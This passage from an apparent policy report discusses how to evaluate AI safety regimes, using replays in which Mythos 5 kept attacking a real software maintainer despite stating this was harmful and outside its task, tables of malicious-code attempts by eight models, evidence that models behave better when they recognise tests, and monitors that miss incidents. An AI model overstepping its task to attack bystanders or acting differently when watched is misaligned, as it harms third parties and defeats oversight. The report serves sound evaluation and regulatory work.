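AISI researchers later replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They restarted the agent from a written summary of its earlier work, and they added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

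With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A supervisor who tested this model by questioning it would have thought it far safer than it was.

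Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated.

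| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | under 10% |
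| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | under 10% |

With 100 to 500 runs per model, the largest differences are too big to be due to chance. But it isn't clear how well GPT-6 Astra's 32% predicts its behavior in real use. A model that treats its surroundings as fake may attack because it expects no consequences, in which case the test overstates the danger.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test, while Anthropic's more recent models did so much more often and rarely attacked. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the fall from 60% to almost nothing came from safer models or from models better at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring this ability, warns that recognising a test can bias results in either direction.

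A low rate can also reflect a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle rather than a moral objection. A later, more capable model with the same attitude might succeed.

#### How far recognition can distort a comparison

In an invented example, a supervised developer's model attacks in 2% of test runs and an unsupervised developer's model in 10%, a ratio of 0.2. The supervised model recognises the test in 80% of runs and never attacks in those runs, while the other model never recognises it. The supervised model's attacks therefore all come from the remaining 20% of runs, where its rate is 2% ÷ 0.2, or 10%. The two models attack at the same rate when they don't recognise the test, so the adjusted ratio is 1.

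Some experimental evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, training reduced covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the training also made the model more explicit about being in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's reasoning, and fell when they added them.

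Analysts can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that found signs of recognition in a model's internal activity on about 26% of the problems in one popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

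More realistic tests help because a model is less likely to recognize them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that a model asked to decide whether transcripts came from tests said yes for at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The rate for tests designed to imitate ordinary use was much closer to the rate for real conversations.

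However, realistic tests of dangerous abilities can put bystanders at risk. AISI's July exercise was realistic partly because it used the real internet, which also let the agents reach real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and has since tightened internet access. Fully simulated tests can't hurt bystanders, but models can more easily recognise them as tests.

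#### Whether tests can measure a regime

Tests like AISI's also measure the model without some of its protections. If a supervisor persuaded developers to install better filters, fewer attacks would succeed in ordinary use, but a test with the filters off would show no improvement. An evaluation of the regime would have to run each test once with the filters on and once with them off.

Tests go out of date as well. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building its simulated network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts. Once every new model gets the top score, a test can't be used to tell developers apart, and replacing it interrupts the comparison over time.

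Tests are still useful as an early warning. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, tested before its release, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. But a regime should get credit for better test scores only if incidents outside the tests also fall, or if models show no more sign of recognising the tests than before.

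### What to arrange before a regime starts

Much of the uncertainty in the invented case exists because nobody collected the relevant information in time. A government could avoid some of this uncertainty by planning the evaluation along with the regime, although each of the following steps has a drawback.

**Baseline data.** Developers should record incidents and long tasks for at least a year before supervision begins. The small counts of 12 and 6 account for about two thirds of the statistical uncertainty in the invented case. A two-year baseline with counts of 24 and 12 would narrow the interval to between 0.28 and 2.0. Anthropic's search shows that a developer can reconstruct part of a baseline from old transcripts if it kept them. The search needs to be thorough, since Anthropic's first one missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

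The main objection is that the danger could grow while a government waits for the data. Requiring developers to keep their records now would shorten the wait, but stored conversations are a privacy risk, and companies will worry about lawsuits over what the records contain. Developers may also become more careful once they expect supervision, which would lower the baseline failure rate and make the regime look less effective than it is.

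Every developer needs to use the same definitions of an incident and a long task, and the same rules for when two incidents count as one. The reporting laws in California, New York and the EU don't provide these. Any definition will become outdated quickly, because a task that seems long one year may be routine the next. A developer could also split long tasks into short ones to improve its figures. The regulator can add new definitions as needed, as long as it also keeps counting under the old ones, which means more paperwork.

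**Usage reports from firms just below the threshold.** These firms are the most natural comparison group, and an error in their task count can erase the effect, as the change from 60 million to 80 million did above. But lawmakers set a threshold to spare smaller firms, and a duty to report brings them partly into the regime. If they become more careful because officials are watching, the comparison will understate the benefit of supervision. A separate statistical office could collect only task and incident counts and keep them from the supervisor, but it still couldn't count the use of downloaded models.

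Auditing randomly sampled tasks, inside and outside the regime, would replace the guessed detection rates with measured ones. Auditors could choose the dates at random so that developers can't prepare. If auditors found 20 incidents at supervised developers and 16 were already on record, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 92%.

Even that interval includes the 60% at which the benefit of supervision disappears. Finding 20 incidents at a rate of 25 per 100 million would mean reviewing about 80 million long tasks, which only software could do. Anthropic has run a larger search, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts for its model Claude to review. But an AI reviewer may miss the same incidents as the developer's own monitors, and the audit would then overstate the detection rate. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's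 monitors would probably not have flagged one of Mythos 5's earlier break-ins, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Random audits also take staff away from the developers that worry the supervisor most.

**Staggered starts.** If a lottery picks two of the five developers to join the safety regime first, there are ten possible pairs. Even if the chosen two then have the best records, this would happen by chance one time in ten, so the result can't reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If developers instead join one at a time in random order, there are 120 possible orders, which makes a significant result possible, though still unlikely with so few incidents.

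The objection is serious because a catastrophe could happen at a developer still waiting its turn. Developers that start early would also complain that rivals had fewer restrictions. A compromise is to apply basic duties to everyone at once and stagger only the most intensive part, such as placing examiners inside companies. The study would then measure what the examiners add, but not the effect of the whole regime.

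The same 40 incidents produced ratios of 0.20, 0.06, 0.375 and, with the baseline, 0.75, so a supporter or critic could pick whichever suited them. An analysis plan published in advance would specify the outcome, the denominator, the corrections and the range of inputs to try. It should also specify how to treat a developer that merges, closes or crosses the threshold partway through.

An analysis plan may become outdated within a year as new models are released, so analysts need to be able to change it, provided they date each change and make it before they see the results it affects. Publishing the full plan in advance, including the test scenarios, would help developers train their models for the tests. The regulator can instead publish the scoring rules and deposit the scenarios with an outside body until the evaluation is over, but the public can't check the quality of the tests until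 then.
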